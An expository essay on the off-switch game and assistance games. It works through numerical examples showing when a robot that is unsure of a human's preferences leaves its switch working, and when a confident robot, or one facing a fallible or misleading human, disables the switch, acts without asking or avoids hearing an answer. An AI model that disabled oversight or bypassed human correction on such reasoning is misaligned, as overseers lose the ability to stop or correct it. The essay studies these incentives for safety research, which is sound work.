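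Σ_θ b(θ) · E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ R̄(sₜ, aₜ)], where R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a; θ)

The right-hand side is what a robot would calculate if it were certain that R̄ was the true objective, so the uncertain robot and the certain one rank every plan in the same order. The step is valid because θ affects only how much an outcome is worth, not which outcome occurs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a version of this result for a robot that learns from a human for a while and then works alone.

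If the garden robot gives a probability of 0.5 to losing 8 points for driving through the flowers, and can learn no more, it acts as if it were certain that the flowers were worth the average, 4 points. Driving through them scores 12 − 4 = 8 and the path scores 10, so it takes the path. At a probability of 0.2, the average is 1.6 points, and it drives through the flowers because that scores 12 − 1.6 = 10.4. In both cases, it has the same reason to resist correction as a literal optimiser with that average objective.

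A robot that is unsure of its objective can do better if it is able to ask its owner what she wants. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to her, and doing nothing is worth 0. The average is 2, so a robot that cannot ask will act, and half the time it will do 6 points of damage. If it can ask, and she answers correctly, it will act only when the action is worth +10. Even if asking subtracts 1 from the result, it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4 on average, so the robot asks. A robot that was certain the action was worth 2 would not ask, because it would act whatever she said, and asking would only reduce the result from 2 to 1.

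An unsure robot does not always ask:

| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Act | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −5.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 8 | 0 |

With these numbers, asking is best when the probability that the action is good is between 0.1 and about 0.83. Larger stakes widen that range. If the action is worth +1,000 or −600 and asking still subtracts 1, the robot asks unless it is more than 99.8% sure that the action is good or more than 99.9% sure that it is bad. The robot has no reason to ask if the answer cannot change its decision. For example, if it thinks an action is worth either +10 or +2, it will act in both cases.

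Russell therefore sees the main difference between the standard model and his own as whether the machine keeps receiving information about people's preferences while it runs. A system that stopped learning about people after training would act on the average of its beliefs about their preferences, however uncertain those beliefs were. An off switch is one way for people to keep providing information, and the off-switch game models when a robot will leave the switch enabled.

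Russell says that a robot in an assistance game will generally be "minimally invasive", leaving alone whatever has an unknown value, but uncertainty alone does not produce this caution. Suppose the robot thinks a garden ornament is equally likely to be worth +5 or −5 to its owner. The average is zero, so if the robot can learn nothing more, it will smash the ornament to save a step. If it might learn the answer tomorrow, it has a reason to wait, because it can still remove the ornament then but cannot restore a broken one. The garden may also contain evidence, since somebody put the ornament there and has kept it, which suggests that she likes it. Russell cites work by Shah and colleagues on this kind of evidence. He adds that even a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences will take actions that give her more options.

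### Random, indifferent and easily satisfied machines

A robot that is unsure of its objective still calculates which choice is best and makes that choice every time. In the example above, it would ask, which has an expected score of 4 points. Acting has an expected score of 2, and tossing a coin between acting and doing nothing has an expected score of 1.

A robot that is unsure of its objective also differs from one that is indifferent to shutdown. A designer could make a robot indifferent by adjusting its reward so that it received the same total whether or not anyone switched it off. That robot would have no reason to resist, but also no reason to keep the switch working or to mention a problem that might lead its owner to use it. For the unsure robot, its owner's reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something she would not like, and it does better with that evidence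 than without it.

Stopping at "good enough", which some designers might prefer, limits how far a machine optimizes its objective but does not correct the objective. If the garden robot accepts any route that scores at least 10 on the proxy reward, the routes scoring 12 and 10 both qualify, and the robot has no reason to avoid the flowers.

Uncertainty about facts is much closer to goal uncertainty. The garden robot does not know whether the soil is soft or whether the designer cares about her flowers, and mathematically both are hidden variables with probabilities. They differ in their sources of evidence, since the robot can test the soil with a probe but needs evidence from people to learn whether the designer cares about her flowers. A robot that is unsure only about the soil may still consult the designer, because she knows the garden. But once it is sure that the ground is firm, her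 order to stop gives it no reason to stop.

The term "goal uncertainty" is misleading in one respect, because the robot in an assistance game is certain that its aim is to maximise the human's reward. It is unsure only of what that reward is. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell finds it puzzling that AI researchers who accepted uncertainty about the world mostly overlooked uncertainty about objectives, even in areas such as medical treatment. The preferences of patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers all matter in treatment decisions, and nobody knows them at the start.

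### Russell's position in October 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Russell responded in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* that it was about time.

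InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that interview, reports that Russell regrets the word "alignment", which he says he first used in this sense in 2014. He thinks it has led people to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, a goal he considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and leave it to run by itself.

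This is consistent with his earlier argument. A perfectly aligned machine, in the sense he rejects, would be a standard-model machine that happened to have the right objective, and according to step 1, nobody can supply that objective. In his alternative, the machine must keep learning from people for as long as it runs. The cancelled release supports his doubts about current methods more than it supports this alternative. OpenAI found the faults by testing the model and then decided not to release it, so the correction did not depend on the model being unsure of its goals.

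Russell supports regulation as well as changes to machine design. InternetUA reports that he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development, and called instead for mandatory state certification of models before they reach the market. He compared the models to airliners, which may not carry passengers without long testing and a safety certificate.

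## The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing raised the possibility of keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". That works only if the machine leaves its switch alone. Some have argued that a machine would have no reason to interfere unless a programmer gave it an instinct for self-preservation. Others, including Stuart Russell in his example of a coffee-fetching machine, reply that almost any objective gives it a reason. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016, presented at a conference in 2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell examined these informal arguments using a game simple enough to solve exactly.

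Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that pursues its stated objective literally has a reason to disable its off switch, unless the human never makes a mistake. A robot has a reason to keep the switch working if it is unsure what the human wants and treats her use of the switch as evidence about it. They write that Soares and colleagues, in 2015, had got only as far as a robot that is indifferent to shutdown.

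### The moves and the payoffs

The robot is considering a single action. Its value to the human is U, which she knows and the robot does not. The robot has only a probability distribution over U. Switching the robot off is worth 0, so a positive U means that the action is better than nothing and a negative U means that it does harm. The robot moves first and has three options:

- **Act.** It carries out the action at once and bypasses the human. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
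- **Wait.** It tells the human what it proposes to do and leaves the switch working. She then either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off.
- **Switch itself off.**

| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would block the action | Payoff if she would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

As in any assistance game, both players receive the same payoff. The robot earns nothing for staying on or being obedient, so it has reason to wait only if waiting benefits the human. Like Russell's wider argument, the game covers only robots that already aim at what the human wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such a robot a difficult open problem.

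Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead. If she allows nine in ten of the actions that are worth 5 to her, π(5) = 0.9. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs about U. If Δ is positive, the robot waits. If Δ is negative, it acts when E[U] is positive and switches itself off when E[U] is negative.

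### Why waiting is never worse

The first theorem concerns a human who blocks all harmful actions and no others, so π(U) is 1 when U ≥ 0 and 0 when U < 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call her rational in a much stronger sense than the everyday one, since she never misjudges a proposal.

The proof splits the robot's expectation of U into two parts. Let G be the expected benefit, which counts U when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Let B be the expected harm, which counts the size of U when it is negative and 0 otherwise. Neither G nor B can be negative.

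1. A robot that acts gets the benefit and the harm, so acting is worth E[U] = G − B.
2. A robot that switches itself off gets 0.
3. A robot that waits gets the benefit without the harm, because the human blocks every harmful action. Waiting is worth G.
4. Waiting therefore beats acting by B and beats switching off by G. Δ compares waiting with the better of the two, so it is the smaller of these margins: Δ = min(B, G).
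5. Since B and G are at least zero, so is Δ, and waiting is never worse than the alternatives.
6. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, B and G are both above zero, and waiting is strictly better.

The proof holds even if the robot is almost certain that the action is good, as long as B is not exactly zero. It also holds if the robot is almost certain that the action is harmful, in which case the robot does better to propose the action and let the human refuse than to switch itself off.

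A robot that is certain of U has either no expected harm or no expected benefit, so Δ = 0. Waiting then ties with the best alternative, so even a slight disadvantage makes it suboptimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is no longer optimal if such a robot thinks the human might decide wrongly. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that when messages reduce the human's utility, a robot with no uncertainty always avoids her supervision, even if she is rational. They conclude that a human who values her role as supervisor should not penalise the robot for contacting her.

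### Booking a hotel

Russell's *Human Compatible* illustrates the theorem with a personal assistant that is deciding whether to book its user an expensive hotel. The assistant estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. The average is 10, so if its only options were to book or do nothing, it would book.

The assistant can instead ask her first. There is a 60% chance that the booking is worth more than zero to her, and in those cases it is worth 30 on average, so she approves and the assistant books. In the other 40% of cases she refuses and the result is 0. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once. This difference is the expected harm that her refusals prevent, 0.4 × 20 = 8.

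Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works out a second case in which the assistant is much more confident. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, so it is 90% sure that she will like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The assistant still prefers to ask, but only by half a point. The same arithmetic for two further beliefs shows what happens when the assistant expects her to refuse, and when it is sure that she will approve:

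| Range of possible values | Book at once | Ask first | Do nothing | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 0 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −60 to 40 | −10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 to 90 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The incentive therefore shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident, but it does not disappear. If reading the message takes one point's worth of the user's attention, the first assistant still asks (17 against 10), while the second books without asking (40 against 39.5). Russell describes the general result as a "nonnegative incentive" for the robot to let people switch it off. This incentive can be tiny, so a designer who relies on it needs to know its size.

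### Free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a theorem about the value of information that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Someone betting on a horse, for example, might calculate one probability from the jockey's name and another from everything known about the race.

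Good proved that an agent who maximises expected utility can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Suppose an agent must choose among several options and can first make an observation. For each option j and result k, let g(k, j) be the probability of the result multiplied by the expected utility of the option given that result. An agent who chooses without looking has to pick one option for all results, so the best expected utility it can get is max_j Σ_k g(k, j). An agent who looks first can pick the best option for each result, which gives an expected utility of Σ_k max_j g(k, j). The second number is at least as large as the first, because an agent who looks can still pick the same option for every result.

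The user's answer about the hotel is an observation with two results:

| | She approves | She refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 18 | −8 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better option in each column | 18 | 0 | 18 |

An assistant that asks can choose the better row for each column and gets 18, while one that does not ask must choose a single row for both columns and gets at most 10. The two numbers would be equal only if one row were at least as good as the other in both columns, because then the answer could not improve the decision.

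Others had found the theorem before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s, in a manuscript later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists the theorem's conditions. The agent must be certain that it will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. The observation must also not change the options or their consequences. Skyrms illustrates this second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. Asking a person a question can have a similar effect because, as Neth points out, the assistant's proposal might change what the user wants.

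Neth also argues that a robot might not value information at all. Good's theorem fails for agents that give extra weight to the worst case, for agents that work with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, and for agents that suspect they may update wrongly. The last group could be large, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable and an advanced system might well know that its own updating is only approximate.

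This objection has limited force against the first theorem. When the human blocks exactly the harmful actions, waiting yields the greater of U and 0, which is at least as good as acting or switching off, whatever U turns out to be. Even a robot with an unusual attitude to risk would therefore have no reason to avoid waiting, provided it was sure of the human's judgment and bound by her decision. Neth's objection becomes serious once the human can be wrong or the robot can mishear her.

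The comparison with Good's theorem is imperfect in another way. An agent who gathers information remains free to do whatever it likes afterwards, but a robot that defers cannot hear "no" and go ahead anyway. The robot loses nothing by this if the human is perfectly reliable, because it would never want to overrule her, but if she is fallible, it might want to hear her answer without being bound by it.

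The value of information also gives the robot no reason to prefer the switch over other sources of evidence. In the game, the human's decision is the only evidence about U, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

### A switch that is pressed at random

Being switched off is valuable to the robot only because the human does it for a reason. Suppose that lightning, rather than the user, switches off the hotel assistant. The assistant still goes ahead 60% of the time, as often as the user would allow, but the strikes are unrelated to whether she would like the hotel.

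Waiting is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the bookings that go ahead are no better on average than the ones that are stopped. Booking at once is still worth 10, so Δ has fallen from 8 to −4, although the chance of an interruption is the same. An assistant of this kind would protect itself against shutdowns caused by lightning but would not disable the user's switch.

In general, if an action goes ahead with a fixed probability p, whatever its value, waiting is worth p × E[U]. This can equal the larger of E[U] and 0, for example when p is 1, but can never exceed it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to explain why earlier models produced indifference at most. If a designer models the human as part of the environment, with some fixed chance of pressing the button, the human's decision no longer depends on the value of the action, so the robot has no reason to wait.

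Some later work on shutdown starts from a button of this kind. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a model by Elliott Thornley in which an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or press the button itself. If the agent leaves it alone, the button has a fixed probability of being pressed. Thornley proves, under six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers its prospects with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button if it prefers its prospects with the button pressed.

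Thornley's result does not contradict the off-switch game, because in his model the agent learns nothing from a press about whether its plan was good. The second half of his result also explains why a designer cannot just reward a robot for shutting down. If the reward is large enough to outweigh the task, the robot will switch itself off and do no work. The uncertain robot in the off-switch game avoids this, because waiting is better than both acting immediately and switching itself off.

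A robot could also defer for reasons other than uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the robot's task, so that no amount of success at the task could justify ignoring it. The robot would then obey the instruction even if it learned nothing from it.

### A human who sometimes makes mistakes

The second theorem allows for a human who is more likely to err when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give her this policy:

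π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here β measures how error-prone the human is, and at β = 0 she makes no errors. Other papers often use β for the human's reliability instead. If β = 10, she allows an action that loses her 10 points about 27% of the time, but one that loses her 50 points less than 1% of the time. As β grows without limit, the probability that she allows any given action approaches 50%.

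They also assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The theorem is then:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

- μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and |μ| is its size without the sign.
- σ² measures how spread out the robot's belief is. Its square root, σ, is the standard deviation.
- π′(U) is the slope of the human's policy, or how fast her chance of allowing the action rises as U rises. E[π′(U)] is the average slope over the robot's belief.
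- C is a *correction*, in which the human overrides what the robot would have done alone. If μ is zero or more, the robot would have acted, so she corrects it by switching it off. If μ is negative, she corrects it by letting the action go ahead.
- Pr(C) is the probability of a correction.

The formula comes from a standard property of the normal distribution, E[U π(U)] = μ E[π(U)] + σ² E[π′(U)]. The left-hand side is the value of waiting. When μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ² E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she switches the robot off. When μ is negative, the calculation is the same except that the best alternative is worth 0.

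The second term, |μ| Pr(C), is what the robot would expect to lose if the human's corrections were unrelated to U. The first term is what it gains because her corrections depend on U. This gain is large when the robot is unsure about U and when her decisions respond strongly to it. If the average slope is negative, so that she tends to block better actions more often, waiting is never the best choice.

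Take a robot with μ = 10 and σ = 20, and a human with β = 10. Averaging her policy over the robot's belief gives a 64.8% chance that she allows the action, so Pr(C) = 0.352. The average slope is 0.01405. Then:

Δ = 400 × 0.01405 − 10 × 0.352 = 5.62 − 3.52 = 2.10

The robot waits, even though it expects her to stop it about a third of the time and some of those decisions will be mistakes. A robot with the same average estimate but a standard deviation of 5 behaves differently:

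| Robot's belief (μ = 10 in both rows) | No human error (β = 0) | Some error (β = 10) | Coin toss (β = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (σ = 20) | Δ = 3.96 | Δ = 2.10 | Δ = −5 |
| Confident (σ = 5) | Δ = 0.04 | Δ = −2.31 | Δ = −5 |

Both robots wait for a human who never makes mistakes, but if she sometimes makes them, the confident robot acts without her because it regards most of her interventions as errors.

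These figures depend on a bell-shaped belief and a particular pattern of mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem so that the action's value is random, with probabilities both players know. Benavoli and colleagues describe that version as more rigorous but artificial, because its irrational human minimises her own utility.

In their own version, the robot learns the human's preferences from her choices between pairs of options, and her mistakes come from difficulty telling similar options apart. They prove again that a robot should always wait for a rational human if it is unsure of her preferences, and that a robot with no uncertainty should never wait for a fallible one. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 error-prone choices before deciding what to do. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her preferences never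 waited. For robots that kept a probability distribution, calculating it more precisely made relatively little difference.

That supports the claim that some uncertainty is necessary when people make mistakes, but it does not show that uncertainty is enough. The confident robot in the table is a counterexample. How far a robot should trust a human who errs, lies or lacks information is a large, separate question.

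### Too much uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making the robot as unsure as possible, even though a larger σ strengthens its incentive to wait. They consider a designer building a robot for an unknown customer. Market research gives her a distribution of how much customers value the action, and the robot will also receive a noisy signal of this customer's preference. She could keep the robot very unsure by programming it to treat the signal as less reliable than it is.

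In their calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule would give for the actual evidence. Uncertainty beyond that point still increased the robot's incentive to wait but reduced its value to the customer. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The reason is that the human can veto a bad proposal but cannot supply a good one. Suppose the hotel assistant can propose only one of two hotels. The user would gain 10 points from one and lose 10 from the other, and she will refuse the wrong one. Her earlier remark points to the right hotel with 80% reliability. An assistant that gives the remark its proper weight proposes the hotel it points to, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. An assistant that treats the remark as meaningless has to guess, so its proposal has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5 points.

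The second assistant is safer in the sense that it has more reason to keep the user involved. Asking her gains it 5 points over the best it can do alone, compared with 2 for the first assistant. But it is less useful to her. If there are ten hotels and she would like only one, the first assistant's proposal is still worth 8 points, provided the remark is still 80% reliable, while the second assistant's guess is worth only 1. She is protected from a bad booking in every case, but with the second assistant she will usually end up with no hotel.

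Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also expect human oversight to become harder to secure as an AI system's decisions grow more complex, because each increase in the system's incentive to wait will then reduce its usefulness more.

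## Human error, misleading signals and private information

The first off-switch theorem assumes that the human never misjudges a proposal and that the robot hears her correctly, knows nothing that she does not, and maximises expected value. If any of these assumptions fails, the robot may have a reason to go ahead without her, even when its prior is correct.

### A toddler with an off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler an off switch. The car's uncertainty about what it should do is low, and a toddler could hardly understand a fault in its driving, let alone respond to it. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the toddler's limited reasoning.

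Suppose driving on is worth 10 points with probability 0.99, but with probability 0.01 the car has a fault and driving on is worth −100. Stopping is worth 0. Without an off switch, the expected score is 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 points. A toddler who presses the switch on 30% of trips, whether or not there is a fault, lowers this to 0.7 × 8.9 = 6.23. An adult who makes the right decision 95% of the time raises it to 0.95 × 9.9 − 0.05 × 1 ≈ 9.36. The car therefore has a reason to give the switch to the adult and keep it from the toddler.

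*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* turns this kind of sum into a general rule. The original paper's theorem about mistakes assumes a bell-shaped belief, and its calculations also use one particular pattern of error. Neither is often a natural assumption. The 2017 analysis replaces both with five numbers. Three of these are the probability that the action is beneficial, its average benefit if it is, and its average harm if it is not. Together they give the expected benefit G and the expected harm B, as in the proof of the first theorem. The other two are the probability a that the human allows a beneficial action and the probability b that she blocks a harmful one. Then:

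- Acting at once is worth G − B.
- Asking is worth aG − (1 − b)B.
- Acting beats asking when (1 − a)G > bB.

The left-hand side of the last line is the value the human would lose by blocking good actions, and the right-hand side is the loss she would avoid by blocking bad ones. (The condition printed in the paper is missing a term, which this version restores.) The rule is exact only if her chance of making a mistake does not depend on how much is at stake. Someone who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake does less damage than the rule implies.

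A robot that is inclined to act has a reason to bypass a human who refuses too readily, but not one who approves everything. If the human approves everything, then a = 1 and b = 0, so asking her is worth exactly as much as acting, but she also gives no protection.

Benavoli and colleagues object to this model's irrational human, who minimises her own utility. Their objection does not affect the calculations, because when there are only two options, the wrong choice is the worse one.

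### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

In the off-switch game, the human can only allow or stop what the robot proposes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) let the human give orders. They point out that a self-driving car should give way when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

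In each round of their model, the human orders one of several actions, and the robot either carries it out or takes a different one. The human knows the true objective and usually orders a good action, but sometimes makes a mistake. One type of robot always obeys. Another estimates the objective from all her orders so far and takes the action that scores best on that estimate.

Suppose a woman either always prefers tea or always prefers coffee, and a robot initially assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. Every evening she orders the drink she prefers with probability 0.8 and otherwise names the other by mistake. An obedient robot that brings whatever she orders is right 80% of the time, however long it works for her. A robot that brings whichever drink she has ordered more often is right 80% of the time on the first evening, 89.6% on the third and 94.2% on the fifth.

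Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot of the second kind never does worse, on average, than an obedient one. It can always obey, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. They also proved that this robot obeys every order if and only if the human never makes a mistake. If she never does, each order rules out every objective under which another action would have been better, so her latest order is the best action under all the objectives that remain.

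When the human makes mistakes, a designer therefore cannot have both full obedience and the best results. In the long run, the best robot obeys only correct orders, which are 80% of them in the tea example. In simulations with 10 actions, each with 10 features, the robot's eventual advantage over an obedient one was larger when the human made more mistakes. The advantage also took longer to appear in those cases, because her orders were weaker evidence of what she wanted.

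Some methods of inference make a robot more obedient at the start than others. A robot that uses the *maximum likelihood estimate* ignores its prior and adopts whichever objective best fits the human's orders. It will follow the human's first order if any robot that infers preferences would. Milli and colleagues consider this a useful way to give people the benefit of the doubt. They want robots to decide intelligently when to obey in the long term, but to err on the side of obedience for now, because a robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly contain errors.

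In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) illustrate their model with a cook who compares pairs of risottos that differ only in the amount of butter. The robot estimates her taste from these comparisons and finds a new recipe. It can then use the new recipe, keep her old one, or let her choose. When two recipes are close, her choice is nearly random.

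A robot that is certain of this cook's taste never lets her choose. If it knows that the new recipe is 5 points better and that she would pick it 95% of the time, letting her choose gains 4.75 points on average instead of 5. The result is weaker if she reports that two similar recipes seem the same to her, instead of picking one at random, because the robot then loses nothing by letting her choose between clearly different recipes.

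Benavoli and colleagues also show that the human does best by describing her preferences honestly, because the robot is trying to give her what she prefers. They note an exception for a human who makes random errors. She may momentarily rank two options the wrong way round and, by that mistaken ranking, do best by misleading the robot. They expect honesty to be the best strategy over repeated games but leave the proof to later work.

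### Misleading answers

Neth gives several reasons why a person's answer might not match what they want. A noisy line might turn "yes" into "no". The person might be lying, perhaps for strategic reasons, or deceiving themselves about what they like. A better microphone could fix the noisy line, but the other causes are harder to remove.

Neth returns to the assistant that is 90% sure its user will like an expensive hotel. If she would like it, the booking is worth 45 points on average, and if not, it is worth −5. Asking her first is worth 0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e, where e is the probability that her answer is wrong. Booking at once is still worth 40, so the assistant books without asking once e passes about 1.2%.

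By the same calculation, the less confident assistant, which is 60% sure, can expect a value of 18 − 26e from asking and 10 from booking at once. It will ask unless her answers are wrong more than about 31% of the time.

| Chance of a wrong answer | Confident assistant asks (booking at once: 40) | Less confident assistant asks (booking at once: 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.50 | 18.00 |
| 1% | 40.09 | 17.74 |
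| 2% | 39.68 | 17.48 |
| 10% | 36.40 | 15.40 |
| 30% | 28.20 | 10.20 |
| 35% | 26.15 | 8.90 |

Nearly all of the confident assistant's loss comes from mistaken refusals, which account for 40.5 of the 41 points that multiply e. In general, a robot that is inclined to act will ask only if e is below B/(G + B). This limit shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If the assistant thinks the booking is worth between −1 and 99, it stops asking once the error rate reaches about one in ten thousand. Neth accepts that an error rate above 1% might seem pessimistic, but a similar example exists for any error rate above zero.

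Asking twice can help if the errors are independent, as they might be on a noisy line. Suppose each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the confident assistant cancels only after two refusals. It will then cancel a good booking 0.25% of the time instead of 5%, and asking is worth 40.35, slightly more than booking at once. However, the user has to accept that a single "no" will not stop the assistant. Asking twice also doesn't help if the user is deceiving herself, since she would give the same wrong answer both times.

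A designer might try to make the robot ignore the possibility of misleading answers. Neth doubts this is feasible for every kind of training. It would also leave the robot with a poor understanding of people and handicap it in tasks such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

### Hearing an answer and being bound by it

According to Neth, the confident assistant declines to ask because deferring would also mean giving up the option of booking after a refusal. Its choice is therefore consistent with Good's theorem, which implies that an agent of its kind can never expect to lose from free information.

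Suppose that 2% of the user's answers are wrong and that the assistant is free to ignore them. A refusal lowers the probability that she would like the hotel from 90% to about 16%. Booking is still worth 2.8 points on average, because she gains 45 if she would like it and loses only 5 if she would not. The assistant therefore books whatever she says and expects 40 points, the same as if it had not asked. If it must obey a refusal, it expects 39.68 points.

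The less confident assistant would cancel after a refusal even if it were free to go ahead, so it loses nothing by being bound by the answer. More generally, when a robot is inclined to act and the answer is a plain yes or no, it accepts a binding answer only if it would have complied anyway.

This matters for an off switch that cuts the power because the robot cannot overrule the human once she uses it. A robot that expects to disagree with her decision therefore has to disable the switch beforehand. Leaving the robot free to overrule her would remove its incentive to disable the switch, but then she could not stop it, and Neth calls a robot that listens and then ignores the answer "cold comfort".

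### Declining free information

Good's theorem does not cover robots that give extra weight to bad outcomes, work with ranges of probabilities or doubt their own updating. Such a robot might also decline to hear an answer it would not have to follow, which matters once human answers can mislead.

Some decision rules, including one defended by the philosopher Lara Buchak, give extra weight to bad outcomes. In a simple version, the robot starts with the value of a plan's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose a hotel is worth 20 points to the user with probability 0.2 and −10 otherwise, and her answers are right 90% of the time. Booking without asking is worse than doing nothing, which is worth 0, under both this rule and ordinary expected value. So if the robot doesn't ask, its better option is to do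 nothing.

If the robot asks and follows her answer, it has an 18% chance of gaining 20, an 8% chance of losing 10 and a 74% chance of 0. The average is 2.8, so a robot that maximises expected utility asks. The cautious rule gives −10 + 0.92² × 10 + 0.18² × 20 = −0.89, so the cautious robot does not ask. If it heard a "yes", it would book, because the same rule would then give booking a score of about 4.4. Before asking, it judges the risk of acting on a mistaken "yes" to be too high, and it can avoid that risk only by not hearing the answer.

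This robot does no harm, but it misses a chance to be useful. The same calculation applies to a robot that is already doing something of known value when a person might ask it to switch to something riskier. That robot would have a reason to avoid hearing the request.

Robots that use ranges of probabilities can have a similar problem. Imagine an assistant that knows its user likes exactly half of all hotels but has no idea how often she is sarcastic. Booking a hotel gains 12 points if she likes it and loses 10 if she does not, for an average of 1, so the assistant would book. Then she says "Lovely." Because she may be sarcastic, and the assistant doesn't know how likely that is, the probability that she likes the hotel could now be anything from 0 to 1. "Awful" would have the same effect. If the assistant judges each option by its lowest possible average, it will not book after either remark,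 so it does better by ignoring them.

Robots in the third group doubt their own updating. If the confident hotel assistant trusts its user completely but thinks there is a 2% chance that it will act on the opposite of her answer, asking is again worth 39.68. Being free to overrule her doesn't help, because the error occurs in what the assistant does after hearing her answer. Neth expects such doubts to be common in advanced systems, because even approximate Bayesian updating is computationally hard and a system could realise that it is a physical machine that can malfunction. According to Neth, any chance of faulty updating, however small, creates some situation in which the system should refuse free information.

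Designers could avoid the first two groups by building only machines that maximise expected utility. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and to unknown probabilities, and may want machines that share these attitudes. None of this shows how often a real system would refuse to listen. Neth leaves open whether current AI systems follow any such decision rule.

### When each side knows something the other does not

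Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the human perfectly rational and the payoff shared, but gave each player private information. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files with an AI assistant's help. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

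| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user refuses on version 1.0, where the average is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and approves on version 2.0, where the average is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2. The average over the four equally likely cases is then (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, but her refusals no longer block the legacy code that would have worked. The average is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do without talking, and it requires the assistant to sometimes act without asking a user who makes no mistakes.

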